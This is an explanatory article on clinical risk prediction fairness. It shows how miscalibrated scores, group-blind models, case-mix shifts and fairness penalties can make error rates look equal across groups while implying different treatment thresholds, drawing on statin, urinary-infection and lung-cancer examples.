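Underestimating risk can also make two groups' error rates look equal. If a model underestimated risk in the group with the higher incidence, that group's TPR and FPR would both fall towards those of the other group. Equal error rates would then depend on a higher implied threshold for that group, and some patients with a true risk above 7.5% would go without a statin. An audit of error rates could give the same reassuring result whether the model overestimated risk in one group, leading to overtreatment, or underestimated it in the other, leading to undertreatment.

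### Poor ranking behind equal true-positive rates

An audit for equal opportunity compares only the TPRs, so inflated risk scores can hide that the model ranks one group's patients badly.

A hypothetical group M has the same size and incidence as H, but its records often lack a cholesterol measurement, so the model can't separate its patients by risk as well as it can in H. Based on the data available to the model, 300 patients in M have a risk of 13%, 300 have 7% and 400 have 6%. The AUROC is 0.60 in M, compared with 0.69 in H.

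With correct scores, doctors would treat the 300 patients at 13%, and the TPR would be 39/84, or 46.4%. Someone would probably ask why this is so far below H's 71.4%. Suppose instead that the model overstates risk in M by 10%. The patients at 7% then get a score of 7.7%, so doctors treat 600 people and the TPR rises to 60/84, the same as in H. The AUROC is still 0.60. To reach the same number of true positives, doctors treat 200 more people in M than in H, and the FPR is 59.0% in M compared with 37.1% in H.

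An auditor who also compared FPRs would notice the disparity. Hardt and colleagues show that if the ROC curves are continuous, some pair of thresholds always gives two groups the same TPR, however poorly the model ranks patients in one of them. Requiring equal FPRs as well is much stricter. Under full equalized odds, performance in every group is limited by the group that the model predicts worst, so extra false positives cannot make up for poor ranking.

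### What exactly is hidden

The audit of H and L was correct. Doctors' decisions do satisfy equalized odds, apart from a 1.5-point difference in FPR. People who will have a heart attack or stroke are as likely to get a statin beforehand in L as in H. Of the standard fairness metrics, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) identifies only calibration by group as a property of the risk score rather than of the decisions.

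The auditor could not see that the parity depends on treating patients in L at a true risk of 4.7% or more and patients in H at 7.5% or more, or that correcting the scores would remove it. If someone recalibrates the scores in L and keeps the same threshold, 300 patients lose their flag and the TPR gap of 35.7 points appears. This gap is the violation that the miscalibrated scores had hidden.

Sometimes only unequal thresholds can explain equal TPRs. Under Camp's conditions, which H and L meet, a common threshold on the true risk gives the group with the higher incidence the higher TPR, unless it flags everyone or nobody. If two such groups have equal TPRs, the group with the lower incidence must have the lower implied threshold, meaning that doctors treat its patients from a lower true risk. An auditor who knew the risk distributions of H and L could have drawn this conclusion from the TPRs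 alone.

Despite the inflation, the difference between the groups still appears in other measures calculated from the records, including the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged patients who go on to have the outcome.

| Gap (L minus H), in percentage points | Correct scores | L inflated by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | −35.7 | 0 |
| FPR | −28.2 | +1.5 |
| PPV | 0 | −7.5 |
| False omission rate | −1.0 | −2.0 |

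Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that for any yes-or-no prediction, a suitably weighted sum of these four gaps equals the product of two quantities. The first is the mean squared error that remains when the flag is the only information about a patient. The second is the difference between a group's share of the patients with the outcome and its share of those without it. L has 33.3% of the patients with an event and 51.1% of those without, and changing the scores cannot alter these shares.

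The weighted total can therefore shrink only if the flags become more informative. With correct scores, the total is 0.01005, and the TPR and FPR gaps account for 82% of it. After the inflation, the total rises slightly to 0.01021, and the gaps in PPV and false omission rate account for about 103% of it, because the small FPR gap now runs the other way. Elzayn and Goldin stress that the identity is descriptive and does not determine which gaps are worse.

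Wrong outcome records can also hide a disparity. Bernhardt and colleagues consider chest X-ray models in a setting where doctors have underdiagnosed some groups. A model that has learned to repeat the underdiagnosis may show no disparity when researchers test it on records with the same omissions, while one that reads the images correctly may appear to make more errors in the underdiagnosed groups. A calibration curve drawn from those records would be just as misleading, so recalibration would not expose the problem. In the running example, by contrast, the recorded outcomes are correct and only the scores are wrong.

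### How exact the parity can be

Miscalibration can equalize both error rates only if it moves a group to a point that is also on the other group's ROC curve, and such a point may not exist. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) gives an example in which the two curves do not intersect, so no choice of thresholds can equalize both rates. The paper also notes that even where curves cross, reaching the crossing may require thresholds that accept far too few or far too many people. In H and L, no thresholds produce exactly the same pair of rates unless doctors treat everyone or nobody, so some gap in the FPR was bound to remain.

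The inflation must also be the right size. With only three risk levels, any inflation from 50% up to just under 275% works, because it flags the same 400 patients in L. If risks varied smoothly, L's rates would change gradually, and only a much narrower range would bring them close to H's. Near-perfect parity is therefore usually a coincidence. Partial masking is easier to produce, because any overestimation that pushes some of L's patients over the threshold narrows the gap, at least until L's rates overtake H's.

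Developers can deliberately equalize error rates by adjusting thresholds or by building the constraint into training. In tests on generated patient data, *KAISEN* (2026) found that optimizing thresholds reduced equalized odds violations more consistently than the other methods did. Pfohl and colleagues (2022) explain that training constraints typically work through some combination of shifted thresholds, induced miscalibration and a worse fit to the data. A model trained this way may therefore reach parity through miscalibration, as with the inflated scores in L, and an audit of its error rates would confirm only that the training had achieved parity.

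Parity can also arise unintentionally in a group-blind model, which does not use group membership as an input. In 2025, Pfohl and colleagues showed that such a model satisfies equalized odds at every threshold if the disease produces the same findings in both groups and only its incidence differs. Suppose the model's only input is a symptom that 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have in both group A and group B. The groups are the same size, but the incidence is 20% in A and 5% in B. The model gives everyone with the symptom a score of 36%, their average risk across both groups. At a threshold of 30%, it flags all of them, so each group has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%.

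The actual risk of a person with the symptom is 50% in A and 17% in B. With correct scores, the same threshold would flag everyone with the symptom in A and nobody in B. The model satisfies equalized odds because its scores don't reflect the difference in incidence, which also makes them miscalibrated in both groups.

### Only errors near the threshold matter

The inflation in L raised all 1,000 scores but changed the treatment of only 300 people, because an error changes a flag only if it moves a patient across the threshold. If the model had given L's patients scores of 4%, 5% and 30%, it would have predicted 69 events instead of 42 but flagged the same 100 people as a correct model. In a related result, Mishra and colleagues proved that a score that rises with the event rate has the highest clinical utility recalibration can achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold.

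On the other hand, miscalibration can be harmful even when the average predicted risk is correct. Suppose the scores in L were 1.33%, 8% and 10%. The expected events would total 8 + 24 + 10 = 42, the number that occur, so L would pass a check of calibration-in-the-large. But doctors would treat the same 400 people as under the 60% inflation, and L's error rates would match H's just as well.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports offsetting errors in synthetic data based on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The study grouped patients who were similar in the features that predict the outcome, then compared predicted with observed outcomes in each group. It found no detectable error overall, but the predictions understated illness in the sickest groups and overstated it in the others. In a separate analysis of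 APACHE IVa, a score that predicts death in intensive care, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate in a low-risk group that made up half of the stays. Such an error could have a large effect at a low threshold but none at a high one.

Coarse scores cause a further difficulty. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that if a tool reports only a few risk categories, the categories can be calibrated even though the thresholds between them differ by group.

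The direction of a calibration error matters as well as its size. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a 2026 scoping review, reports criticism that some common summaries of calibration error treat overestimation and underestimation similarly. If the implied threshold were 5% in one group and 10% in another, both would be 2.5 percentage points from the nominal 7.5%. The groups would look equal if we compared absolute errors at the threshold, even though doctors would start treating patients in one group at half the risk required in the other.

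## Where does miscalibration that differs between groups come from?

The symptom example above showed that a group-blind model can reach equal error rates even if no one designed it to. How miscalibrated its scores are depends on the incidence in each group. Suppose again that the model's only input is a symptom that 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients have in either group. Each group now has 1,000 patients, and 4% of A and 12% of B are ill.

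| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Patients with the sign | 224 | 272 | 496 |
| Ill patients with the sign | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Risk with the sign | 14.3% | 35.3% | 25.8% |
| Risk without the sign | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

The model gives everyone with the sign the pooled risk of 25.8%. A decision threshold of 20% therefore flags all of them, and both groups again have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. With correct scores, the same threshold would flag no one in A, and the groups would differ by 80 percentage points in TPR and 20 in FPR.

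The inflation in group L had to be roughly the right size to hide a gap. Here the match is automatic, because any score that depends only on the findings has the same distribution among ill patients in A and B, and likewise among healthy patients. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

odds of disease = [p/(1 − p)] × [P(findings | ill)/P(findings | healthy)]

The second factor is the same in both groups (for the sign it is 0.8/0.2, or 4). The model gets the first factor wrong because it uses the pooled incidence of 8% for p, which should be 4% in A and 12% in B. At every score, the true odds are therefore 0.48 times the model's odds in A and 1.57 times in B, so the model overstates risk in A, where incidence is lower, and understates it in B. If the findings were more finely graded than a single sign, a nominal threshold of 20% would mean an implied threshold of 10.7% in A and 28.2% in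 B.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues (2025) place this case in a wider framework. They distinguish between models that predict an outcome from its causes, such as a heart-risk score based on smoking and blood pressure, and models that infer a disease from its effects, such as fever. For each type of model, they describe two simple ways groups can differ.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of risk factors differs across groups (one group may smoke more, for example), but people with the same risk factors have the same risk whatever their group. Under outcome shift, the measured risk factors have the same distribution across groups, but people with the same measurements have different risks depending on their group because something unrecorded differs, perhaps air pollution or access to care.

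The sign example is a case of label shift, in which the incidence differs between groups, but ill patients have the same findings in both groups, and so do healthy patients. Under presentation shift, the incidence is the same but the disease causes different findings, as it would if a heart attack caused chest pain less often in women than in men. Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. In all of these patterns, group membership is associated with unobserved differences that cause the findings or the outcome, but is not itself a cause.

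For each pattern, Pfohl and colleagues worked out what the best possible predictor guarantees, with and without group membership as an input.

| Difference between groups | Calibrated within groups, group-blind | Calibrated within groups, using group | Equal error rates, group-blind | Equal error rates, using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
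| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Several at once | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means that the pattern does not guarantee the property, though it could still hold by chance. "Equal error rates" here means equal at every threshold. The only "Yes" for equal error rates is for a group-blind model under label shift. By the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, such a model cannot be calibrated within groups unless it predicts perfectly. Any group-blind model has equal error rates under label shift, even if it is poorly fitted.

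Pfohl and colleagues checked these results on simulated data, with 50,000 patients for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. They trained models without group membership, models with it as an input, and separate models for each group. Using group membership made no difference under covariate shift. In all the other basic settings, the models trained without it were miscalibrated within groups, while the models that used it were calibrated and predicted better overall.

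Their label-shift setting shows how large the effect can be. The incidence is 50% in one group and 10% in the other, and the model's only input is one measurement, which averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. These settings imply that a score of 50% from the best group-blind model corresponds to a true risk of 70% in the high-incidence group and 21% in the low-incidence group. At a threshold of 50%, both groups have a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 8%. Adding group membership as an input makes the scores correct, but the TPR and FPR then differ between the groups. The TPR is 84% in the high-incidence group and 46% in the low-incidence group, and the FPRs are 16% and 2%.

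### When the inputs reveal the group

A model without a field for race or sex can still behave like one that has it. Pfohl and colleagues show that this happens when the other inputs identify the group almost perfectly. The model is then calibrated within groups, and its error rates differ between them.

For example, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models to detect fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, after deleting half of the positive cases among women to widen the difference in incidence between women and men. The models did not receive the patient's sex, but a second classifier could predict it from their internal representations of the images with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then retrained the models so that women and men with the same diagnosis had similar representations, which in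 effect imposes label shift on the representations.

| | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Fluid in the lungs, aligned within diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Enlarged heart, aligned within diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The calibration gap is the difference between women and men in how far the observed frequency is from the average score. As the error rates converged, this gap grew from 1 percentage point to 7 for one condition and 5 for the other. The AUROC barely moved, so someone who checked only accuracy and equalized odds would have judged the change a success.

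Parikh and colleagues also found that this can happen by accident. In Dutch census data, again after they had deleted half of the positive cases in the lower-incidence group, ordinary training gave an equalized odds gap of only 0.05 but a calibration gap of 0.22. But in data on crime in US communities, a calibration gap of 0.23 came with an equalized odds gap of 0.20.

### Removing race from a calculator for urinary infections

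Doctors who suspect a urinary tract infection in a feverish baby need a urine sample, which at that age usually means inserting a catheter. The UTICalc calculator estimates the child's risk of infection from a few clinical facts and recommends a catheter if the risk is 2% or more. The first version, V1, from 2018, used age, sex and circumcision status, the height of the fever, whether the fever had another apparent source, and whether the child was Black. In 2022 its developers replaced V1 with V3, which drops race and adds the duration of the fever and any earlier urinary infection.

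Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions on test records. They built a decision tree that covers both the catheter and the later choice of antibiotics, and recorded which patients' recommendations changed.

| Change from V1 to V3 | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
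| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

The share of children recommended for a catheter hardly changed (59% with V1 and 56% with V3), but the recommendations shifted from other children towards Black children. The difference in TPR between the groups fell from 0.44 to 0.14. Anderson and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for this improvement, which seems too low. The drop of 0.30 is only twice its standard deviation, and each of their resamples contained 100 children, of whom only the infected ones count towards the TPR.

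The expected utility of the decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.950 with both versions. The difference in expected utility between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that V3 improved equal opportunity without improving outcomes.

That conclusion depends on calibration, because Anderson and colleagues calculated expected utility from the model's own probabilities. If V3 overstates risk in one group, the calculated benefit of a catheter in that group is also wrong. To address this, they measured calibration error by race and repeated the comparison with recalibrated scores, and the overall expected utility still did not differ between versions. But their measure, expected calibration error, averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so it cannot show whether V3 overstates risk for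 Black children and understates it for others.

The framework above suggests that it might. V1 gave Black children lower scores than other children with the same clinical facts. If this reflected a real difference in incidence, removing race would raise Black children's scores above their true risk, lower other children's scores below theirs, and narrow the TPR gap. The recommendations that changed did so in these directions. But V3 also has two new inputs, which may account for some of the difference that race had captured, so comparing V1 with V3 does not isolate the effect of removing race.

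Differences in testing may also explain part of the difference in incidence. According to *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guideline counted white race in girls and non-Black race in boys as risk factors when doctors decided whose urine to test. Doctors who test fewer Black children may find fewer of their infections. If so, V1 understated their risk, and V3 may have corrected an error rather than introduced one. The narrower TPR gap is consistent with either possibility.

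### Moving a model to another hospital

A model can also become miscalibrated when clinicians use it in a hospital or practice with a different case-mix, meaning the kinds of patients seen there. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the effect of a new case-mix depends on the direction of prediction. Diagnostic models infer a disease from its effects, so if only the incidence changes, the TPR and FPR stay the same but the model becomes miscalibrated. Prognostic models predict an outcome from its causes, so if only the risk factors change, the model stays calibrated but its TPR and FPR change.

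In a simulation, van Amsterdam trained a diagnostic model for a screening programme where the incidence was 20% and then used it in a hospital where the incidence was 50%. The ROC curve was the same in both places. But the odds of disease were four times as high in the hospital, so hospital patients with a score of 20% had a true risk of 50%.

He took his evidence from practice from a review of cardiovascular models that other researchers had tested on new patients. The change in AUROC between the original study and the new one varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the review had no usable figures on calibration. Many diagnostic models also include causes of disease, such as age, so the two types are rarely fully distinct.

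UTICalc V3 offers a partial test. Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, applied it to 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals. At the 2% threshold, its TPR was about 96% and its FPR about 65% in the development data, compared with 96% and 66% in Canada. However, 84 infections occurred for every 100 that the model predicted, with a confidence interval from 69 to 99. (Kinlin and colleagues call this underprediction, but a ratio below one means that the model predicted too many.) A lower incidence would leave the error rates stable and make the scores too high on average. But the calibration slope was also far below 1, which a change in incidence alone cannot explain. Kinlin and colleagues did not report results by race.

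If incidence changes by different amounts in different groups, an equalized odds audit can miss the resulting miscalibration. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) imagine a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one group. They prove that equalized odds still holds if the findings among ill and healthy patients in each group have not changed, but the groups' PPVs can diverge.

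Suppose groups A and B both had an incidence of 8% when the developers built the model. A score of 25.8% for patients with the sign would have been correct in both groups, and both would have had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. If the incidence then fell to 4% in A and rose to 12% in B, the error rates would stay the same, but the score would be wrong in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan present the stability of equalized odds as a reason to choose it. That stability is also a weakness for an auditor who repeats the same check every year, because the result would still be reassuring after the score had become wrong.

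Parikh and colleagues observed this when they trained models on data with equal incidence in both groups, aligned the representations within each outcome, and tested the models on data with increasingly unequal incidence. The equalized odds gap stayed small, at 0.05 with equal incidence and 0.03 at the widest difference in incidence, while the calibration gap grew.

### Lung cancer patients at five centres

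The groups that an audit compares can be hospitals. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) used clinical data and blood tests from centres in Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy and Spain to predict how people with advanced lung cancer would respond to immunotherapy. They used the same 50% threshold at every centre. Among patients who survived at least six months, the model correctly predicted survival for 96% at the Greek centre, significantly more than at the others. For disease control, the true positive rate was 96% at the Greek centre and 63% at the Italian one.

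The FPRs did not differ significantly between centres. If the model's scores were simply too high at the Greek centre, the FPR there should have been higher too. But the test set had only 274 patients, about 55 per centre, so a real difference in FPR could easily have gone undetected.

To examine calibration, Prelaj and colleagues took the logistic regression for the outcome with the largest significant TPR difference. They re-estimated its intercept separately for each centre, using patients held out during training, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This multiplies the predicted odds for every patient at a centre by the same factor, which is the correction that label shift requires. They calculated the TPR and FPR before and after re-estimation.

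If a gap closes after such a correction, it came from differences in the level of the scores. A gap that remains could come from the centres' risk distributions, from poorer ranking at one centre, or from a calibration error that an intercept cannot fix. Prelaj and colleagues report the rates before and after correction in a supplementary table. In the article, they attribute the variation mainly to uneven data quality and imbalances in the test sample. They also point to one input, a doctor's rating of how well the patient copes with daily life, which may differ between institutions. If doctors at one centre rated similar patients as fitter, the same score would correspond to a different risk there, even if incidence were the same at every centre.

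### Small groups and selective records

A pooled model mostly fits the larger group. If B made up 90% of the patients in the sign example, the pooled risk after a positive sign would be 33.5%. This is within 2 percentage points of the true risk in B but 19 points above the true risk in A.

Adding group membership as an input removes this error only if the model can learn from enough patients in the small group. Pfohl and colleagues predicted income from US census records of about 950,000 people. The smallest group, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, had 8,910 members. The group-blind model was miscalibrated for them, and adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, although a separate model for the group did. They suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the reason.

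*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* reports a similar pattern. Among Black patients for whom a pooled model predicted a five-year risk of about 28%, almost 36% had the event. A model for Black patients alone came closer, predicting 30% where about 33% had the event. Outcome shift could produce this result as easily as under-representation could.

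Selective records are harder to detect. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a patient's chance of entering the records depends only on the model's inputs and group membership, the best predictor that uses both remains calibrated for the whole population. If that chance depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong in the same way for every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

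In one of their simulations, 80% of healthy people in both groups entered the records, but only 50% of ill people in the first group and 25% in the second did. A model that fitted these records perfectly would give a person with a true risk of 20% a score of 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. At a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors would treat the person in the first group but not the person in the second. A calibration curve drawn from the same records would still lie on the diagonal for both groups, because those records omit the same patients.

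## What did the experiments on heart-disease risk models find?

Two experiments published in 2022 tested what happens when developers train a heart-disease risk model to have more equal error rates. Parikh and colleagues had to alter their data to widen the difference in incidence between groups, but heart-disease incidence already differs by sex and race. Guidelines also specify the scores at which doctors should act, and both experiments used the statin thresholds of the time, 7.5% and 20%, which US guidelines replaced in 2026.

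### The thresholds of the 2019 guideline

The Pooled Cohort Equations have separate versions by race and sex to allow for differences in incidence. Even so, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) cite reports that the equations misestimate risk for groups defined by race, sex and socioeconomic status, and for patients with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

The 2019 guideline used a 20% threshold in addition to those at 5% and 7.5%. Doctors were to consider a moderate- or high-intensity statin for patients with a risk between 7.5% and 20%, and a high-intensity statin for those above 20%.

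The 7.5% threshold dates from 2013, when the guideline committee considered 5% and 7.5%, the ten-year event rates in the control groups of several prevention trials. For each threshold, the committee compared how many people must take a statin to prevent one cardiovascular event with how many must take it to cause one extra case of diabetes. At 7.5%, both moderate- and high-intensity statins would prevent more events than they caused cases of diabetes. If the committee had set the threshold where events prevented equal cases of diabetes caused, it would have been about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and 6% for high-intensity ones. The 7.5% threshold implies the ratio of 12 unnecessary prescriptions to one necessary one, but the committee did not use that ratio to choose the threshold.

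The guidelines do not suggest that the committee set the thresholds to allow for errors in the equations, although some physicians believe it did. If they were right, correcting the scores without moving the thresholds would change treatment in a way the committee had not intended.

### An experiment on six cohorts

In the first experiment, researchers at Stanford University combined data from six US cohort studies. They included 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of heart attack, stroke or heart failure and did not take statins. The researchers divided them into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black, because doctors use the equations for white patients for everyone who is not Black.

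They compared three kinds of model:

- The unconstrained model is a logistic regression that uses the inputs of the Pooled Cohort Equations, including race and sex, plus body mass index.
- The group-recalibrated model starts from the unconstrained model's scores and adjusts them separately in each group to match observed frequencies.
- The penalized model has the same inputs as the unconstrained one, but its training objective adds a penalty for differences between groups in FPR and FNR at 7.5% and 20%.

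To measure calibration at the point where treatment changes, the researchers introduced the threshold calibration error:

threshold calibration error = nominal threshold − implied threshold

The threshold calibration error is positive when the model overestimates risk at the threshold and negative when it underestimates it. In the running example, the error is zero for H and 0.028 (7.5% − 4.7%) for L after the inflation. To compare groups, the researchers calculated the standard deviation across the four groups, here called the spread, of the threshold calibration error and of each error rate.

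The table gives the results for all four groups together, with 95% intervals. The implied thresholds follow from the errors by subtraction.

| | Unconstrained | Group-recalibrated | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold calibration error at 7.5% | 0.012 (0.006 to 0.019) | −0.001 (−0.007 to 0.006) | 0.033 (0.025 to 0.047) |
| Implied threshold at 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Threshold calibration error at 20% | 0.006 (−0.013 to 0.023) | 0.000 (−0.019 to 0.016) | −0.236 (−0.335 to −0.129) |
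| Implied threshold at 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

The penalty reduced the spread in FPR at the 7.5% threshold from 0.094 to 0.054. If two groups had one FPR and two had another, a spread of 0.054 would still mean a difference of roughly 10 percentage points between the two rates. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.827 (0.800 to 0.853) without the penalty and 0.822 with it.

Calibration, however, became much worse. The observed risk was about 4% at a score of 7.5%, and near 44% (interval 33% to 54%) at a score of 20%. A person with a true risk of 30% would typically have scored below 20% and missed the recommendation for a high-intensity statin. Low scores overestimated risk and high scores underestimated it, as we would expect if the penalty had squeezed the scores towards the average.

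Most of this error was common to all the groups. At 7.5%, the overall threshold calibration error rose by 0.021, while its spread between groups rose by only 0.007, from 0.004 to 0.011. The experiment therefore only partly reproduces the case of H and L, in which one group's scores were wrong. But a shared error can also make the groups' error rates more similar. If the implied threshold is so high that doctors treat hardly anyone, the FPR is close to zero in every group. This may explain some of the similarity in FPR at a score of 20%, where the implied threshold was 44%.

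The researchers trained penalized models at four strengths and focused on the only model that reduced the spread in FPR while keeping the spread in FNR low at both thresholds. Because the other three did not, developers can't rely on a penalty to produce even this partial parity.

### What recalibration did

At the 7.5% threshold, group recalibration brought the scores closer to observed risk in every group, but the spread in FNR rose from 0.020 to 0.038. Correcting L's inflated scores in the running example also widened the gap. The increase in the experiments is much smaller than in the example, and the spreads are reported without confidence intervals, so some of it could be due to chance.

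At the 20% threshold, the results were less favourable. After recalibration, the overall error was zero, but its spread between groups had grown from 0.016 to 0.038. For Black men, the threshold calibration error went from 0.033 (interval −0.016 to 0.066) to −0.071 (interval −0.196 to 0.008). Their implied threshold rose from about 17% to about 27%, and a model that had slightly overestimated their risk now appeared to underestimate it.

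Both intervals include zero, so this may not be a real deterioration. The researchers set aside only about 2,560 people for recalibration and the same number for testing, and few people in either set had a high predicted risk. Dividing these people into four groups left very little data for adjusting scores near 20%.

The experiments also included a published revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations, which was not trained to equalize error rates. At the 7.5% threshold, its overall threshold calibration error was 0.000 (−0.004 to 0.005), but the spread between groups was 0.018, more than four times that of the unconstrained model. At 20%, the spread was 0.053. Checking the revised equations only on the whole population would have missed the differences in implied thresholds among the four groups at 7.5%.

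### An experiment on 5.8 million insurance records

The second experiment, by Pfohl and colleagues, used far more data, from US insurance claims for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 who had no cardiovascular disease and no earlier statin prescription. The estimated ten-year incidence of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease was almost twice as high in the highest-risk group as in the lowest.

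| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| White | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Other | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Black | 12.8% | 15.0% |

These are estimates because about 82% of the people left the insurer, died or started a statin before ten years had passed, so their ten-year outcome was unknown. Pfohl and colleagues gave more weight to similar people whose outcome was known. This works only if, among people with the same recorded features, leaving the records early is unrelated to when an event would have occurred. Statin prescriptions make this assumption doubtful, because doctors prescribe statins to people they consider at high risk, and the claims may not show why.

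Without a penalty, the TPR and FPR were higher in groups with higher incidence. Both were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, as the earlier results on calibrated scores would suggest. However, the model somewhat overestimated risk in every group.

Pfohl and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between each group's distribution of scores and the whole population's, among people with the same outcome. This penalty targets equalized odds at every threshold. They tried five strengths, from 0.01 to 10. As the penalty grew, the AUROC fell steadily and the differences in TPR and FPR shrank towards zero.

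Weak penalties improved calibration, apparently because the unpenalized model had overestimated risk. Strong penalties worsened it by pulling the scores toward the overall incidence, so the model overestimated risk for people at below-average risk and underestimated it for people at above-average risk. The six-cohort experiment found the same pattern, but this dataset had more than 200 times as many people.

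To judge the effect on patients, Pfohl and colleagues calculated net benefit, which is the events that treatment prevents minus its harms, measured on the same scale. Strong penalties greatly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group at both the 7.5% and 20% thresholds. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, which had moved the implied thresholds, and less came from poorer ranking.

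The researchers were therefore able to recover most of the lost net benefit without retraining the model, by moving each group's threshold to the score at which the observed risk was 7.5% or 20%. This also brought back the differences in error rates, which were now at least as large as those of the unpenalized model. Since the model and the patients hadn't changed, the parity had depended on starting treatment at different true risks in different groups. This result is the two experiments' most direct evidence that miscalibration can hide a violation of equalized odds in real data.

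Pfohl and colleagues separately tested other fairness methods, such as penalizing differences in AUROC or improving results for the worst-off group. Some gave slightly more net benefit than ordinary training in some groups. But once the researchers adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, none did better in any group, so the advantage had come from better calibration at the threshold.

These conclusions about benefit depend on further assumptions. Errors in the outcome records must not differ between groups, and doctors must be free to treat everyone above the threshold. A statin must also lower everyone's risk by the same proportion, and its harms must not depend on risk. Pfohl and colleagues set the proportion at 27.5%, based on an average LDL cholesterol of 3.01 mmol/L, a drug that lowers LDL by 43%, and a 22% fall in risk for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL. If statins worked less well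 in one group, a shared threshold on true risk would no longer give that group the most benefit. The finding that the gaps returned does not depend on how well statins work, because it involves only scores, outcomes and thresholds.

### Other outcomes and databases

An earlier study suggests how far the pattern extends beyond heart disease. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models on records from Stanford's hospitals, a national insurance database and a Boston intensive care unit. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. Patients were compared by race and ethnicity, sex or age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. For each combination, the researchers tested six kinds of penalty at ten strengths.

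Without a penalty, the models tended to be well calibrated within groups but clearly violated equalized odds. For readmission at Stanford, the average score exceeded the observed frequency by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in every racial and ethnic group. These gaps were larger in relative terms because readmission was rare. For Black patients, the excess was 0.7 points and the incidence was 5.8%. The AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients in the "other" category, so some of the differences in error rates probably came from poorer ranking of patients in some groups.

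The penalties made predictions worse within groups in nearly every combination. Some also increased the differences in calibration between groups, but others did not. One penalty was meant to give women and men with the same outcome similar readmission scores, but at full strength the measured difference rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069. The study therefore supports the view that penalties have drawbacks, but it does not show that they always create unequal implied thresholds.

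### New equations and new thresholds

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) adopted the PREVENT equations, which have separate versions for women and men, do not use race, and add kidney function as an input. The table compares the old steps with the new ones, which Khan and Eaton summarize.

| | Pooled Cohort Equations, 2019 | PREVENT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
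| Doctor may consider a statin | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Main threshold for a statin | 7.5% | 5% |
| High-intensity statin | 20% | 10% |

A statin is now also reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. According to Guideline Central, one reason for the lower thresholds is that statins did more good than harm in trials whose participants had a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. The 2022 experiments calculated net benefit only for 7.5% and 20%, so their figures do not carry over to the new rules, although the mechanism applies to any threshold.

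The change affects racial and ethnic groups differently. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied both sets of rules to a national survey of 24,199 adults. Under the main thresholds, the number of adults who already took a statin or would qualify for one fell by 3.0 million. The new equations alone would have cut it by 10.4 million, but the lower threshold restored 7.4 million. The share of Black adults taking or qualifying for a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for white, 1.1 for Hispanic and 0.9 for Asian adults.

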